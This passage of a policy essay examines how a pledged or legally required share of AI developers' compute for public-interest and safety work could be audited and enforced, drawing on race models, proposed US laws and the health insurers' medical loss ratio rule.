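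The figure matches the percentage in OpenAI's 2023 pledge, but it is relative to the compute used by the monitored work, not to total compute. If the monitored work uses 10 of every 100 units of compute, monitoring adds 2 units, which is just under 2% of the new total of 102. Even if OpenAI monitored everything, the system would use 20 units out of 120, or about 17%.

OpenAI could still count all of it towards the pledge under Altman's wider wording of 2024, but that would be relabelling. OpenAI had paused some of its training for two weeks while it strengthened its research systems, and it introduced the monitoring so that it could do risky work more safely. The monitoring may be very valuable, but OpenAI's own research would require it with or without a pledge. US health insurers, which must spend a minimum share of premiums on care, face a similar temptation to reclassify overheads as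 care.

In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) try to define this term for rules that would limit the compute companies use to make AI more capable. They want the limit to slow AI progress substantially, even if companies adjust or reframe their work to avoid the label, and they want reasonable experts to agree on how to classify most activities. The simplest definition that meets both requirements counts everything an AI company does as capabilities work. They reject it partly because companies would then be unable to use their remaining compute for safety.

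As a compromise, they would rather misclassify harmless work as capabilities research than miss real capabilities research, and they largely ignore activities that use little compute. A public-interest pledge could similarly exclude any work whose purpose is in doubt. The accounts would then list monitoring separately, as Dean and Larsen's database does, and it wouldn't count toward the pledge.

Strict rules could discourage useful work, though. A forecast of how quickly AI will automate office jobs would help both a labour ministry and the developer's sales team. If the forecast doesn't count toward the pledge, the developer may produce something less useful that is easier to classify. I expect disputes of this kind to take up much of an auditor's time.

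### What the hardware can prove

Technical checks could reduce the auditor's reliance on the developer's own logs. Gan, citing research by Heim and colleagues, notes that cloud providers can see whether a job is training or inference. Training typically keeps thousands of chips exchanging data for weeks, while inference consists of many short, mostly independent jobs. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and error, makes the two harder to tell apart because the model generates huge numbers of attempts through inference.

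A signed receipt would go further. When a job finishes, a secure component in the chip would record how long the job ran and a digital fingerprint of the program and model, then sign the record with a key that the developer can't copy. The auditor could verify the signature without seeing the model. Nvidia's data-centre chips since the H100 can already sign statements about their own software and security settings, which is called attestation. But receipts only cover the jobs that produce them, so the auditor would still need the total number of chip-hours to notice jobs without receipts.

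Tamper-resistant chips could also enforce a rule. For example, a developer might set its chips to reserve 2% of their hours until the end of 2028 for jobs that carry a health ministry's digital signature. After locking the setting, the developer couldn't undo it when competition intensified. This would be close to the irreversible sacrifice of freedom that Schelling described. The lock would have to withstand an owner with physical access to the chips, plenty of money and excellent engineers.

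| Check | What it could establish | Maturity |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud records | Whether a job looks like training or inference | Usable now where a cloud provider runs the chips |
| Signed receipts | Which program and model ran, and for how long | Partly available; a complete record of all work needs more development |
| Hardware-locked rules | That the chips reserved a share of their time until a set date | A research proposal that would probably need new chips |

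None of these checks can reveal the purpose of an inference job. Cloud records and receipts would look the same for a virus forecast and for advice on training the next model, because only the text of the request differs. An auditor could read the text, but customers may have paid for a service that doesn't retain it. Even the text may not settle the question, because the purpose depends on who uses the answer. A forecast of next year's chip supply might be worded the same for a trade ministry as for the developer's purchasing department.

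### What 20,000 chip-hours are worth

Suppose a developer has 1,000,000 chip-hours a day, which is about 42,000 chips running around the clock, and pledges 2% of them, or 20,000 chip-hours a day. If it supplies those hours on chips one-third as fast as its newest ones, the recipient gets the equivalent of about 6,700 chip-hours a day on the newest chips.

The developer could also supply the hours only at night, when fewer customers want them. That may be fine for a weekly forecast but not for a ministry that needs an answer during an emergency. Or it could run an older model, which costs nothing extra and gives worse answers. If each of these choices halves the value to the recipient (the halves are invented), the pledge shrinks like this:

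| What the developer supplies each day | Equivalent value in hours on the newest chips |
|---|---|
| 20,000 hours on its newest chips | 20,000 |
| The same hours on chips one-third as fast | About 6,700 |
| Those hours only at off-peak times | About 3,300 |
| Those off-peak hours with an older model | About 1,700 |

The recipient gets about 0.17% of the developer's useful capacity, but an auditor who counted only chip-hours would certify 2% in every row.

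Weighting the chips by speed solves part of the problem. If a fifth of the developer's chips are the slow ones, its million chip-hours equal about 867,000 on the newest chips. It then owes 17,300 hours on new chips or 52,000 on old ones, and gains much less by handing over its slowest chips. The weights have to be chosen carefully, since a chip that is three times as fast at training may not be three times as fast at answering questions. The fairest way to set them is probably to run the promised model on each type of chip and measure how many tokens it produces per hour. The pledge should fix that test in advance, along with the minimum model and the hours of service.

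### Counting what the recipient gets

An audit can measure what a named recipient receives instead of what the developer spends. A ministry, for example, can count the tokens it gets, record how long it waits and note which model answers. It doesn't need access to the developer's internal systems, and it doesn't need to classify anything by purpose because it writes the requests itself. A developer that diverts the compute to its own research can't conceal this by labelling the research as public-interest analysis.

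But the ministry can't see the developer's total capacity, so it can't tell whether it is getting 2% or 0.5%. It also can't see whether the developer is skimping on the compute behind each answer, though it could guard against this by sending some of the same questions through an ordinary paid account and comparing the answers.

Pledges of dollar credits are also hard to audit. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic keeps an estimated 85 cents of every dollar of revenue after the cost of serving customers. At that margin, $100 million in free credits at list price would cost about $15 million to supply. The developer could fairly reply that it is short of compute and might have sold the same service for $100 million. Both figures are defensible, so an auditor can't tell which one a pledge of "$100 million of support" refers to. A pledge of tokens from a specified model avoids this ambiguity.

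Both kinds of measurement work best together. Once a year, an auditor could certify the developer's total capacity, using suppliers' records as evidence, and convert 2% of it into a fixed monthly amount of service. The ministry could then track delivery itself, so the auditor would no longer have to work out why the developer ran each of millions of jobs. A recipient that depends on the developer could still overlook a shortfall, so it should publish what it receives. This arrangement also wouldn't help if the developer promised to do the analysis itself, for example by publishing its own warnings about AI risk, because the auditor would again have to check how jobs were labeled.

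### Who gets to look

In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) list the distribution of compute as one of 14 metrics for tracking how far AI has taken over AI research. They consider it relatively straightforward for companies to track and recommend that governments develop ways to collect it confidentially, potentially as industry-wide aggregates. This would protect trade secrets, but an aggregate could hide a broken pledge. If five developers with equal compute each pledge 2% of their compute and one delivers nothing while the others deliver in full, the industry figure would be 1.6%, and the public couldn't tell which company failed. A regulator would need each developer's figures.

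Chan and colleagues think outsiders can also estimate the metric from public sources. Such estimates can be quite good for broad categories. Gan cites one from the research group Epoch AI, which put research and development at about 60% of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025. Anthropic's filing later implied that at least 62% had gone to uses other than serving paying customers, including free users and internal use. But nobody could use this method to detect the compute set aside under a 2% pledge.

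Auditing a developer's compute use requires access to its internal information, and Anthropic has started to give an outside group such access. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published a report on November 5 on how quickly the company is developing AI. Anthropic had given it sensitive internal data and let it interview researchers, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Sam McCandlish, a cofounder of Anthropic, said METR had complete independence to reach its own conclusions, but acknowledged that the company had "redacted a lot", which made it harder for others to check the work. Redaction would matter less for a compute pledge, because an auditor could publish the compute hours owed and delivered without revealing anything about the research.

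Anthropic also plans to embed outside evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. The evaluators would verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor metrics such as the allocation of compute. If Anthropic pledged a share of its compute to public-interest analysis, they could check whether it kept the pledge. But Anthropic would still decide how much access they get, so the arrangement would be more reliable if a contract or law prevented it from shutting them out after a bad report.

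Six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29. They promised to keep track of what their models can do and whether the models behave as intended. Each company is to have staff who check that its controls work, outside auditors who assess them and a board committee that oversees the results. Gan notes that the accord sets no amount of compute for safety research and doesn't say whether it should come from customers or from capabilities research. Since the accord sets no share of compute for the auditors to check, a developer could pass its audit in a year when it gave the public no compute.

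## Proposals for a legal minimum share of compute

A law could set the share of compute that the accord leaves open. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, published *How to pace the US frontier*. The paper suggests that such a law might require every frontier developer in the United States to use at least 70% of its compute on inference for outside customers and at least 25% on safety research that it publishes. That would leave at most 5% for capability research, which is work to make models more powerful. The group offers the figures as examples and calls the proposals tentative.

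Anthropic would have to reorganise most of its computing to comply. Paying and free users together accounted for at most 34% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026, and safety research for roughly 4% of its compute in one July week, according to estimates drawn from its filing.

To reduce the risk of catastrophe, the AI Futures Project wants to slow AI development starting around when AI can replace all of a company's software engineers. The customer minimum would let companies keep earning money from chips they can no longer use for research. A developer could also meet the safety minimum by donating compute to outside safety nonprofits, which is the closest the proposal comes to a pledge with an independent recipient.

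The group also considered capping the risk each company may run, for example at 1% a month, and thinks this would be the best rule if competent assessors ran it. But the group worries that a government could use subjective risk assessments to punish a company it dislikes. A minimum compute share applies equally to every company, and a breach is easier to prove.

### Loopholes in the minimum shares

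Developers could get around the customer minimum in two ways. An outside company could buy inference, use it to generate training data and send the data back to the developer. The developer could also train on its records of what customers asked. The AI Futures Project proposes that developers agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on data from serving customers. Auditors with the same access as a privileged employee would check that developers kept both promises.

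The safety minimum is harder to enforce because much research advances both safety and capability, and the developer understands its own work far better than a regulator does. The group therefore proposes requiring developers to publish the research they do with their safety compute. A developer that used this compute for capability research would be paying for results that all its competitors could use. An auditor would only have to check that the developer published the work, which is much easier than deciding what the work was for.

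However, a developer that has to publish its work may run its safety experiments on something other than its best code to keep that code from leaking, and the results may have little bearing on its real models. The AI Futures Project suggests starting with a minimum of about 5%, low enough that it wouldn't matter much if developers spent all of it on capabilities. Developers would publish all results and most code, with exceptions for details such as a model's architecture. The government could raise the minimum to 25% once the arrangement seemed to produce safety research without too much capability research. The group recommends testing a safety minimum of 5% to 20% now.

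Even then, it expects safety research to help capabilities somewhat. Its model estimates that the 25% of compute for safety would do as much for capabilities as another 5% spent on them directly. The developer would in effect have 10% for capability research, twice what the law would allow.

### An incentive and a call for one third

The Institute for Progress proposes incentives that apply above a danger threshold, rather than a permanent minimum share of compute. The government would first define which automated AI research is dangerous and at what threshold. Incentives would then encourage developers that crossed the threshold to move resources into safety research, wider use of existing AI, or society's ability to withstand harm from AI, for example through better cyber defences. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues at the institute, proposes that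 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, write guidelines on how to split resources between capability research and safety. The guidelines would also explain how to move people and chips without ruining the companies.

This approach imposes little burden if the danger never appears, and the institute says it is unsure whether slowing AI research would be worth it. But recipients cannot count on any compute until somebody declares that a developer has crossed the threshold, and Anthropic's trouble with ambiguous thresholds suggests that the declaration could come late. An incentive also works only while it is worth more to the developer than the compute. In the invented example of a developer with a $10 billion compute budget, a 2% share was worth $600 million a year to the developer in a race, so a $100 million subsidy would not have secured it.

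In 2024 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use, as Gan notes. Budgets include salaries, so a company could reach one third by hiring people but giving them very few chips. If the requirement applied to compute instead, a developer that used two-thirds of its compute for research would have to devote about 22% of its total compute to safety and ethical use. That is close to the 25% in the AI Futures Project's proposal, but the developer could still use about 44% of its compute for capabilities, compared with 5% under that proposal.

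### Why a rule for everyone is easier to keep

A developer that gives up compute loses ground to its rivals unless they all give up the same share. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much this matters using a model in which three developers each choose how much of their compute to put into capability research. A developer that arrives earlier is more likely to win a commercial prize, but faster research also raises the risk of a catastrophe that would wipe out all three.

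Each developer keeps the whole benefit of its own speed and counts only a third of the danger it adds. Gan expresses the result as a hurdle, which is how much one more month of delay must reduce the danger before a developer accepts it. For N developers the hurdle is

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

Here r is the monthly discount rate (0.25%), κ is how much a month's head start improves a developer's odds against a rival (7.5%), and π is the prize's share of what the industry stands to win (one half). With three developers, the hurdle is 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3%. Under a common rule, no developer can win the prize by speeding up, and the industry as a whole bears all the danger, so the hurdle falls to r, or 0.25%.

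Gan then compares one developer's restraint with a rule for all three. Without restraint, each puts 50% of its compute into capability research, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%.

| Share of compute left for capability research | Chance of catastrophe if one developer accepts it | If all three do |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 57% | 6% |

When one developer holds back alone, the effect is only 27% to 30% of what the common rule achieves. The last row shows the share that would be best for the three developers if they decided together. When one developer adopts that share alone, the other two slow only from 50% to 35%.

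Gan assumed the strength of the race in this model, setting κ so that racing developers would choose to spend 50% on research. Halving κ cuts that share to 8%. The ranking of the two approaches seems more reliable than the percentages.

Gan's formula for how long development takes can also price a much smaller sacrifice, such as a 2% pledge. If a developer puts a share x of its compute into capability research, it finishes after T months, where

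2^(T/12) = 1 + √(50% / x) × (2^(18/12) − 1)

The developer finishes in 18 months if it uses 50% of its compute for research, and in 18.2 months if it uses 48%. A pledge that takes two percentage points from research therefore delays it by about a week. Against two rivals that give up nothing, its chance of winning the prize falls from 33.3% to about 33.0%. If the prize were worth $500 billion (an invented figure), the expected loss would be about $1.9 billion. If all three developers gave up the same two points, each would still have a one-in-three chance of winning.

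A law therefore removes most of the competitive disadvantage of complying. Developers would still be tempted to cheat, since one that secretly took back its 2% would gain a week on rivals that complied, so a legal minimum still needs audits and a penalty. An agreement among the companies would need these too, and it could raise antitrust concerns that a statute would avoid.

The law also has to limit capability research, which a safety minimum alone may not do. In the same model, Gan imposes a 25% safety share on all three developers and lets them choose how to use the rest. They increase capability research from 50% to 75%, leaving nothing for customers, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to 53.6%. The model ignores customers' payments, and real companies wouldn't abandon their customers. But they could still meet the safety minimum by cutting customers' compute instead of capability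 research, so it matters that the AI Futures Project pairs its safety minimum with a customer minimum.

### Foreign rivals

A US law can't bind a developer in China. The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States leads by four to eight months, but that China would need about a year to catch up if US development stopped, because much of China's progress comes from copying American models and methods. Slower American progress would leave Chinese companies less to copy or steal. The group adds that the United States could speed up again if China came close to catching up.

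*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) uses similar numbers to model a leader and a follower six months behind. The follower initially gets 81% of its progress from the leader's discoveries. That help fades as the gap closes, so the follower needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped completely. Without a foreign rival, the best common share of compute to keep for capability research would be 0.06%. If the leader keeps that share, the follower overtakes it after about 13.6 months. The leader needs to keep roughly 0.85% to stay ahead until it finishes.

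The AI Futures Project's 5% is well above that line. With 5% for capability research and 25% for safety, the chance that either country causes a catastrophe falls from 80% to 41%, even though the follower keeps racing. The leader's development would take about 33 months instead of 18.

Gan's model also counts against the group's preference for a risk ceiling. The group argues that a ceiling slows development late, when models are most dangerous and time is most valuable, while fixed shares add most of their delay too early. In Gan's calculation, however, a ceiling lowers the leader's risk from 75% to 65% but raises the combined risk from 80% to 97%. This is because the leader slows down just when the follower can catch up, and the follower then has a highly capable model but far weaker safety research. The result assumes that all danger ends when the first country finishes, so every month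 of delay prolongs the danger. If that assumption is wrong, the case against a ceiling may be much weaker.

Foreign competition is a poor objection to a 2% share, which would shorten a months-long lead by about a week. It would be a serious objection to a law that took nine-tenths of a developer's research compute.

### Should customers or research pay?

A minimum share has to take compute from some other use. Gan treats the choice of which use as a problem for a regulator that oversees a single developer. In Gan's scenario, a developer going at full speed puts 50% of its compute into capability research, 5% into safety research and 45% into serving customers. After 18 months, its AI outperforms top human experts at everything. The chance of catastrophe along the way is 75%, a figure taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project.

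The regulator tries to lower that chance within two limits, a service budget and a deadline. In the main case, the budget caps customers' losses at 11.5% of the value they would have received over the 18 months. The deadline, which represents the threat of being overtaken by a rival, requires every level of capability to arrive no more than 12 months late.

Suppose customers pay. Gan values their services by the square root of the compute they get, so cutting their share from 45% to i costs them

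1 − √(i / 45%)

An 11.5% loss lets their share fall to 35.2%, and safety research rises from 5% to 14.8%. This nearly triples the compute for safety but makes learning only about 36% faster, because half of the learning needs no dedicated compute and the rest has diminishing returns. But the knowledge accumulates, so by month 18 the danger in any given month is about 43% lower than it would have been, and the chance of catastrophe over the whole period falls from 75% to 58%.

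Spending the same budget early lowers the chance of catastrophe to 51%. Safety research starts with more than a third of the compute, and its share returns to 5% by the time capability is halfway to its endpoint. Customers lose less when the spending comes early because chips are scarcer and models weaker at the start, and the knowledge gained early reduces every later danger. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the same approach lowers it to 14%.

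Taking compute from capability research reduces the danger by 25% more per unit than taking it from customers, because slower research gives safety knowledge longer to build up. But it also delays the finished model and the release of the chips used to develop it. Gan finds that the compute for extra safety research should come from customers if they could use all of those chips after development ends, and from capability research as well if they could use none. The threshold is a customer share of 63.5% after development ends.

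That threshold depends heavily on the assumptions. If research already takes more than 64% of compute, it should pay for itself however much compute customers could use later. According to Anthropic's filing, at least 73% of its compute spending goes to uses other than serving paying customers, and Gan concludes that Anthropic's research should pay for itself. But the 73% includes free users and internal use, so research alone could take less than 64%.

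A legislature would have to fix a share before anybody knows how well safety research will work. Gan tests constant shares under 13 sets of assumptions. In the ten where safety work doesn't advance capability, choosing in advance adds at most 0.15 percentage points of catastrophe risk at the 11.5% budget, compared with choosing once the facts are known. When safety work does advance capability, the increase reaches 5.9 points if customers can use the released chips. This spillover shortens the delay and reduces what customers lose, so a regulator that knew about it could have required more safety research within the same budget. The tests cover only constant shares, so they don't show whether fixing a front-loaded schedule in advance would add as little risk.

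The fall from 75% to 51% follows from Gan's assumptions and is not a forecast. Gan assumes the danger at each level of capability, and the 75% is someone's judgement. The model has one developer with no aims of its own, and a regulator that can see and control every use of the developer's compute. Research stays at 50% only because the regulator keeps it there. When Gan models racing developers that are free to respond, they speed up and undo part of the benefit.

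### From safety research to public-interest analysis

Gan modelled neither forecasts nor policy advice, so applying these results to them is inference. The fall in risk doesn't carry over, because safety research reduces the danger directly in Gan's model, whereas a forecast for a health ministry helps only if the ministry acts on it. A comparable figure for a 2% share would require estimates of how often better analysis changes a government's decision and how much that decision matters.

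The finding about fixing a share in advance probably carries over better. Estimating the spread of a virus should advance AI research less than safety work does, so there is less spillover to distort the calculation. Spillover could still occur if a ministry asks a thousand questions a week and later records what happened, because this produces scored answers that a developer could use to train a model's judgement. The AI Futures Project's ban on training on customer data would prevent this if it also covered public bodies that pay nothing.

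The case for spending compute early looks much weaker for forecasting than for safety research, because safety knowledge remains useful in Gan's model, while last month's forecast of this week's infections is worth almost nothing now. Ministries may need the most help near the end, when models are strongest and decisions come fastest, but they also need some early forecasts to learn how far they can trust them. A steady share therefore seems the better starting point, perhaps with a right to save some unused hours for an emergency.

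Requiring publication would also be a weaker safeguard against self-serving work. It discourages capability research because rivals can use the results, but it wouldn't discourage a paper arguing that AI companies need lower taxes, which the developer would want to publish. Some of the most useful analysis also has to stay confidential, such as an estimate of who would lose money under a benefits bill that ministers haven't announced. A law would do better to let public bodies choose the questions than to rely on a definition of qualifying work.

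Customers are probably the easier source for a small public-interest share. By Gan's formula, taking two percentage points from a customer share of 45% reduces the value of customers' services by about 2.2% and causes no delay. The developer loses sales but doesn't fall behind its competitors. The AI Futures Project's customer minimum would make customers an even easier source. If the law reserved two of the minimum's 70 percentage points for public bodies, the developer couldn't legally move that compute into research even if the public bodies left it unused. The developer might still want to sell it, but it would probably fetch less than it does today, because every developer would have far more inference to sell.

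### What existing laws and bills require

As adopted, the main AI laws of California, New York and the European Union do not require developers to reserve a share of their compute. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both passed in 2025, require large developers to publish safety policies and report serious incidents. California's law also sets up a group to plan a public computing cluster, but doesn't require developers to supply the chips. The EU's AI Act uses a threshold of 10²⁵ training operations to identify models that may pose systemic risks, but places no condition on how a company uses the rest of its compute.

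Fist and colleagues describe three federal bills that would make developers disclose more, but none of the provisions they describe would reserve compute for any purpose. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would require confidential reports to the Department of Commerce on catastrophic risks from models that developers use internally, and reports of critical incidents within 72 hours. The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced a month earlier, would extend reporting to unreleased models that can speed up AI research. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act of 2025 would protect employees who report legal violations or dangers to the public.

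The FRONTIER Act, which covers much more than disclosure, could contain a minimum share of compute, as could the federal drafts from Anthropic and OpenAI. According to the White House accord, it may make sense to write its controls and audits into law, but Gan points out that each company would still be free to decide how much compute goes into research.

Congress would probably have to act before a federal regulator could enforce a minimum share of compute. The AI Futures Project thinks that the government could slow developers down with little preparation, but that an agency with the power to compel audits might need new legislation. It also thinks state enforcement could be enough for some of its proposals. A legal minimum would make the whistleblower bill more useful, because falling short would then be a violation that employees could report with protection.

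## Health insurers' minimum spending share in the United States

Since 2011, American health insurers have had to spend a minimum share of their premium income on medical care and on improving its quality. The Affordable Care Act, the health reform that Congress passed in 2010, sets the minimum at 80%, or 85% for plans sold to large employers. An insurer that spends less must refund the difference to its customers. Insurers call this share the medical loss ratio because they book the claims they pay as losses.

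Congress wanted to limit how much insurers kept for administration, marketing and profit. A minimum compute share would similarly limit how many of its chips a developer keeps for its own research.

### The formula

The regulation, reproduced in eCFR's *Formula for calculating an issuer's medical loss ratio*, defines the ratio as

(claims + spending on quality improvement) ÷ (premiums − taxes and regulatory fees)

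The insurer rounds the result to three decimal places. It also adjusts its premiums for payments that insurers with healthier customers make to those with sicker ones. Small insurers get some leeway because a few expensive patients can swing their results.

Suppose an insurer collects $100 million in premiums from individual customers and pays $5 million in taxes. It pays $74 million in claims and spends $3 million on a telephone service that it labels quality improvement.

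| | With the label | Without the label |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | $74 million | $74 million |
| Quality improvement | $3 million | None |
| Premiums after taxes | $95 million | $95 million |
| Ratio | 81.1% | 77.9% |
| Rebate | None | About $2 million |

The rebate is the shortfall of 2.1 percentage points multiplied by $95 million, or about $2 million. The insurer spends the same $3 million on the telephone service in both cases, so whether it owes the rebate depends only on how that spending is labeled.

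Under the U.S. Code's *Bringing down the cost of health care coverage*, the test has covered three years at a time since 2014. An insurer with $95 million of premiums after taxes each year could spend $80 million, $78 million and then $70 million. Its third-year ratio would be 73.7%, but it would owe nothing because its three-year ratio would be exactly 80%. A three-year test is reasonable for insurers because they can't predict how many people will fall ill.

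Averaging over three years would be riskier for compute. A developer that owed 2% could supply 3% for two years and nothing in the third, which might be the year when governments most needed the forecasts. If its compute grew 2.5-fold a year, it would have to supply more, about 5.6% in each of the first two years, to skip the third. A quarterly test would prevent developers from skipping a year.

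### Filing, refunds and examinations

Every insurer files an annual report with the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which publishes it online. The report divides premium income among care, quality improvement and everything else. It must include work that the insurer outsources, according to CustomsMobile's *Reporting requirements related to premiums and expenditures*. Congress gave the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, a body of state regulators, only nine months, until the end of 2010, to write uniform definitions, but the association had been collecting insurers' accounts for years.

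An insurer that falls short of the minimum share calculates and pays the rebate itself. Customers don't have to sue, and no official has to decide whether the breach is serious enough to punish. This is the rule's most useful feature for a compute pledge, since a ministry that depends on a developer may not want to confront it.

Earlier state rules were much weaker. Cicala, Lieber and Marone (2018), in *Regulating Markups in U.S. Health Insurance*, count 29 states that had some minimum ratio before the federal one, with a median of only 65%. Even in states that required at least 75% from insurers selling to individuals, more than 40% of coverage in 2010 was in plans below the minimum. State commissioners had approved premium increases based on insurers' cost projections, and didn't enforce the minimum against what insurers later spent. A compute law would probably fail the same way if regulators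 only approved developers' budgets for the coming year.

HHS can also examine an insurer's filing. It gives 30 days' notice and presents its first findings at a closing conference, according to the regulation as reproduced on CustomsMobile. HHS can order the insurer to pay any rebates it owes, with interest, under the section reproduced in FindLaw's *Audits*. An insurer can face civil penalties for inaccurate reports or for refusing access to its records.

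The penalties matter because a refund with interest only weakly deters false labelling. An insurer that is caught pays roughly what it would have owed anyway. If the insurer in the example has a one in two chance of being caught, a false label that would save it $2 million is still worth $1 million to it on average, before interest.

### What insurers have refunded

Insurers refunded $14.4 billion between 2012 and 2025, according to *2026 Medical Loss Ratio Rebates* (McGough, Ortaliza and Cox, 2026), an analysis for the health research group KFF. In 2025 they paid $1.64 billion to about 8.6 million people, an average of $192 each, according to KFF's *Total Medical Loss Ratio (MLR) Rebates in All Markets*. The 2018 figure comes from Fierce Healthcare's *Insurers set to pay out $759M in 2026 MLR rebates* (2026), and the 2022 figure comes from an earlier KFF release.

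| Year of payment | Rebates |
|---|---|
| 2012 (the first) | About $1.1 billion |
| 2018 | $0.71 billion |
| 2020 (the highest) | $2.5 billion |
| 2021 | $2.1 billion |
| 2022 | About $1 billion |
| 2024 | $0.96 billion |
| 2025 | $1.64 billion |
| 2026 (insurers' estimate) | $0.76 billion |

Large rebates mostly reflect insurers' pricing mistakes. McGough and colleagues attribute the 2020 and 2021 peaks largely to steep premium increases in 2018, after the federal government stopped certain payments to insurers, and to patients avoiding doctors during the pandemic. Rebates also lag behind current spending because the test covers three years. Insurers selling to individuals spent an average of 93% of premiums on claims in 2025, but some still expected to owe rebates in 2026 because of earlier profits.

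Cicala and colleagues point out that an insurer stops owing rebates once it complies, but the minimum still influences its costs and prices every year. The size of the rebates therefore doesn't show whether the rule works.

### What insurers counted as quality improvement

Congress let insurers count spending on quality improvement toward the minimum so that they wouldn't cut useful programmes to meet it. eCFR's *Activities that improve health care quality* defines what qualifies, including work such as coordinating treatment for chronic illness and preventing hospital infections. The work must aim at objectively measurable results. Insurers may not count marketing, fraud prevention or activities designed mainly to control costs, and they need HHS approval to count anything else that isn't on the list. A definition of public-interest analysis could use the same default, requiring developers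 to get doubtful projects approved before counting them.

Examiners from the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the HHS agency that administers the rule, have still repeatedly found problems with these quality expenses. In HMO Louisiana's filing for 2014, CMS found expenses that needed better support and more accurate allocation, though the errors didn't affect rebates. CMS found similar gaps in documentation at Hometown Health Providers, and its corrections to the filing as a whole lowered the company's ratios in all three markets.

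Some errors did affect what customers received. CMS recalculated PacificSource's ratios for 2017 and found changes in every state and market covered by the rule. In the student market the new ratio fell below the minimum, so the company owed a rebate. The examiners told PacificSource to ensure that its quality expenses met the definition and didn't exceed what it had spent. CMS gave Alliance Health and Life a similar instruction about the definition after examining its filing for 2022, which contained numerous errors that affected rebates. These reports cover many kinds of mistake, so they don't show how much of the missing money was due to expenses wrongly labeled as quality spending.

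Starting with their 2017 filings, insurers could claim 0.8% of premiums as quality improvement without tracking what they spent, even if it was less, according to CCIIO's *Medical Loss Ratios* (2019), a presentation by the CMS office that conducts the examinations. On $100 million of premiums, this allowance was worth $800,000, a small part of an 80% requirement. The current formula no longer has it. If a developer that owed 2% of its compute could claim the same 0.8 points without providing the compute, it would avoid two-fifths of its pledge.

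In May 2022, HHS tightened the definition of quality improvement expenses, limiting it to those "directly related" to improving quality. CHIRblog, a health insurance blog at Georgetown University, reports that insurers had included marketing and lobbying costs. CMS later barred Medicaid plans, which cover people on low incomes, from counting overheads as quality expenses. Myers and Stauffer's *Prohibited Costs in QIA* explains that unclear rules had led insurers to report very different kinds of expense, which put stricter insurers at a disadvantage.

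In the larger abuse, some insurers paid doctors and hospitals "incentives" that weren't tied to any measure of performance. According to the federal rule notice that CHIRblog describes, these payments inflated paid claims by 30% to 40% in some cases. Suppose an insurer with $95 million of premiums after taxes has $58.5 million in real claims. Its ratio is 61.6%, and it owes about $17.5 million. If it inflates the claims by 30%, the ratio rises to 80.1% and it owes nothing. An auditor who checked only that the money had reached a hospital would have missed the inflation.

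### Higher costs instead of lower premiums

Insurers can honestly meet the minimum by charging less, as Congress intended, or by paying out more. Cicala and colleagues used insurers' annual filings from 2005 to 2013 to find out which option insurers chose. They excluded later years because other large changes to the insurance market began in 2014.

The economists first calculated each insurer's average ratio from 2006 to 2010. Insurers below the new minimum would have to change. Those above it could carry on as before, so they served as the comparison group, along with non-profit insurers, which initially faced no penalty. The economists then used a method called difference-in-differences to measure how far the two groups moved apart after the rule took effect, allowing for permanent differences between insurers, events that affected all of them and the groups' existing trends.

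Their main sample had 184 insurers that sold to individuals. The low-ratio insurers had been spending an average of 71% of premiums on claims. Compared with the other group, they changed as follows:

| | 2011 | 2012 | 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio, in percentage points | +6.6 | +8.2 | +9.4 |
| Claims per customer | +4.8% | +9.5% | +11.2% |
| Premiums per customer | −3.6% | −1.0% | −0.8% |

A single estimate for all three years puts the rise in claims at 6.8%. No premium change in the table is statistically distinguishable from zero. A second version of the analysis, which accounted for how far each insurer had been below the minimum, found lower premiums in 2011, but the effect faded. For employers' plans, claims rose by about 2% and premiums didn't change, although that estimate is imprecise.

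Relabelling doesn't explain much of the increase. Spending on quality improvement was only about 1% of premiums, and all accounting adjustments together raised the ratio by two percentage points more at insurers that would otherwise have owed a rebate than at other insurers. Sicker customers probably don't explain it either. Even if the low-ratio insurers had gained 20% more customers, the new ones would have had to cost 42% more than the old ones to produce the rise in claims.

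Cicala and colleagues think insurers probably offered more generous coverage and put less effort into holding down costs. An insurer that collects $100 and pays $79 in claims must refund a dollar. If its negotiators persuade a hospital to charge a dollar less, it must refund that dollar too, so it pays for the negotiating and keeps none of the savings. Administrative spending at the low-ratio insurers fell by roughly 14%, which fits this explanation, but the economists had only one earlier year of data for comparison.

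The study couldn't distinguish between insurers paying more of the bill, which helps patients, and insurers bargaining less hard and paying a higher price for the same scan, which doesn't. It therefore doesn't claim that patients were worse off. The method also can't detect changes that affected the whole industry equally.

Hall and McCue (2019) take a more favourable view in *How the ACA's Medical Loss Ratio Rule Protects Consumers and Insurers*. They argue that the rule protects consumers by capping insurers' profits and overheads, even though the caps rarely mattered in the law's early years, when most insurers selling to individuals were losing money. The record rebates of 2020 support their view, since customers got back part of a windfall that insurers would otherwise have kept. Both accounts can be right, because the rule returned excess profits but gave insurers little reason to buy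 care cheaply.

### Paying for chip-hours instead of forecasts

A compute law would create a similar problem if it counted only chip-hours. A developer that owes 20,000 chip-hours a day would get the same credit for producing 200,000 forecasts using a tenth of a chip-hour each as for producing 20,000 using a full chip-hour each. If its engineers halved the compute needed per forecast, it would have to find new work for the spare chip-hours or waste them.

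A developer has less incentive to waste than an insurer in one respect. An insurer with higher claims can charge higher premiums and still meet the minimum, so its permitted profit grows with its costs, whereas a developer earns nothing from wasted chip-hours. But the developer may not care whether those chip-hours do any good, and using them up on useless work is easier than finding out what a ministry needs.

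### What a compute rule could borrow

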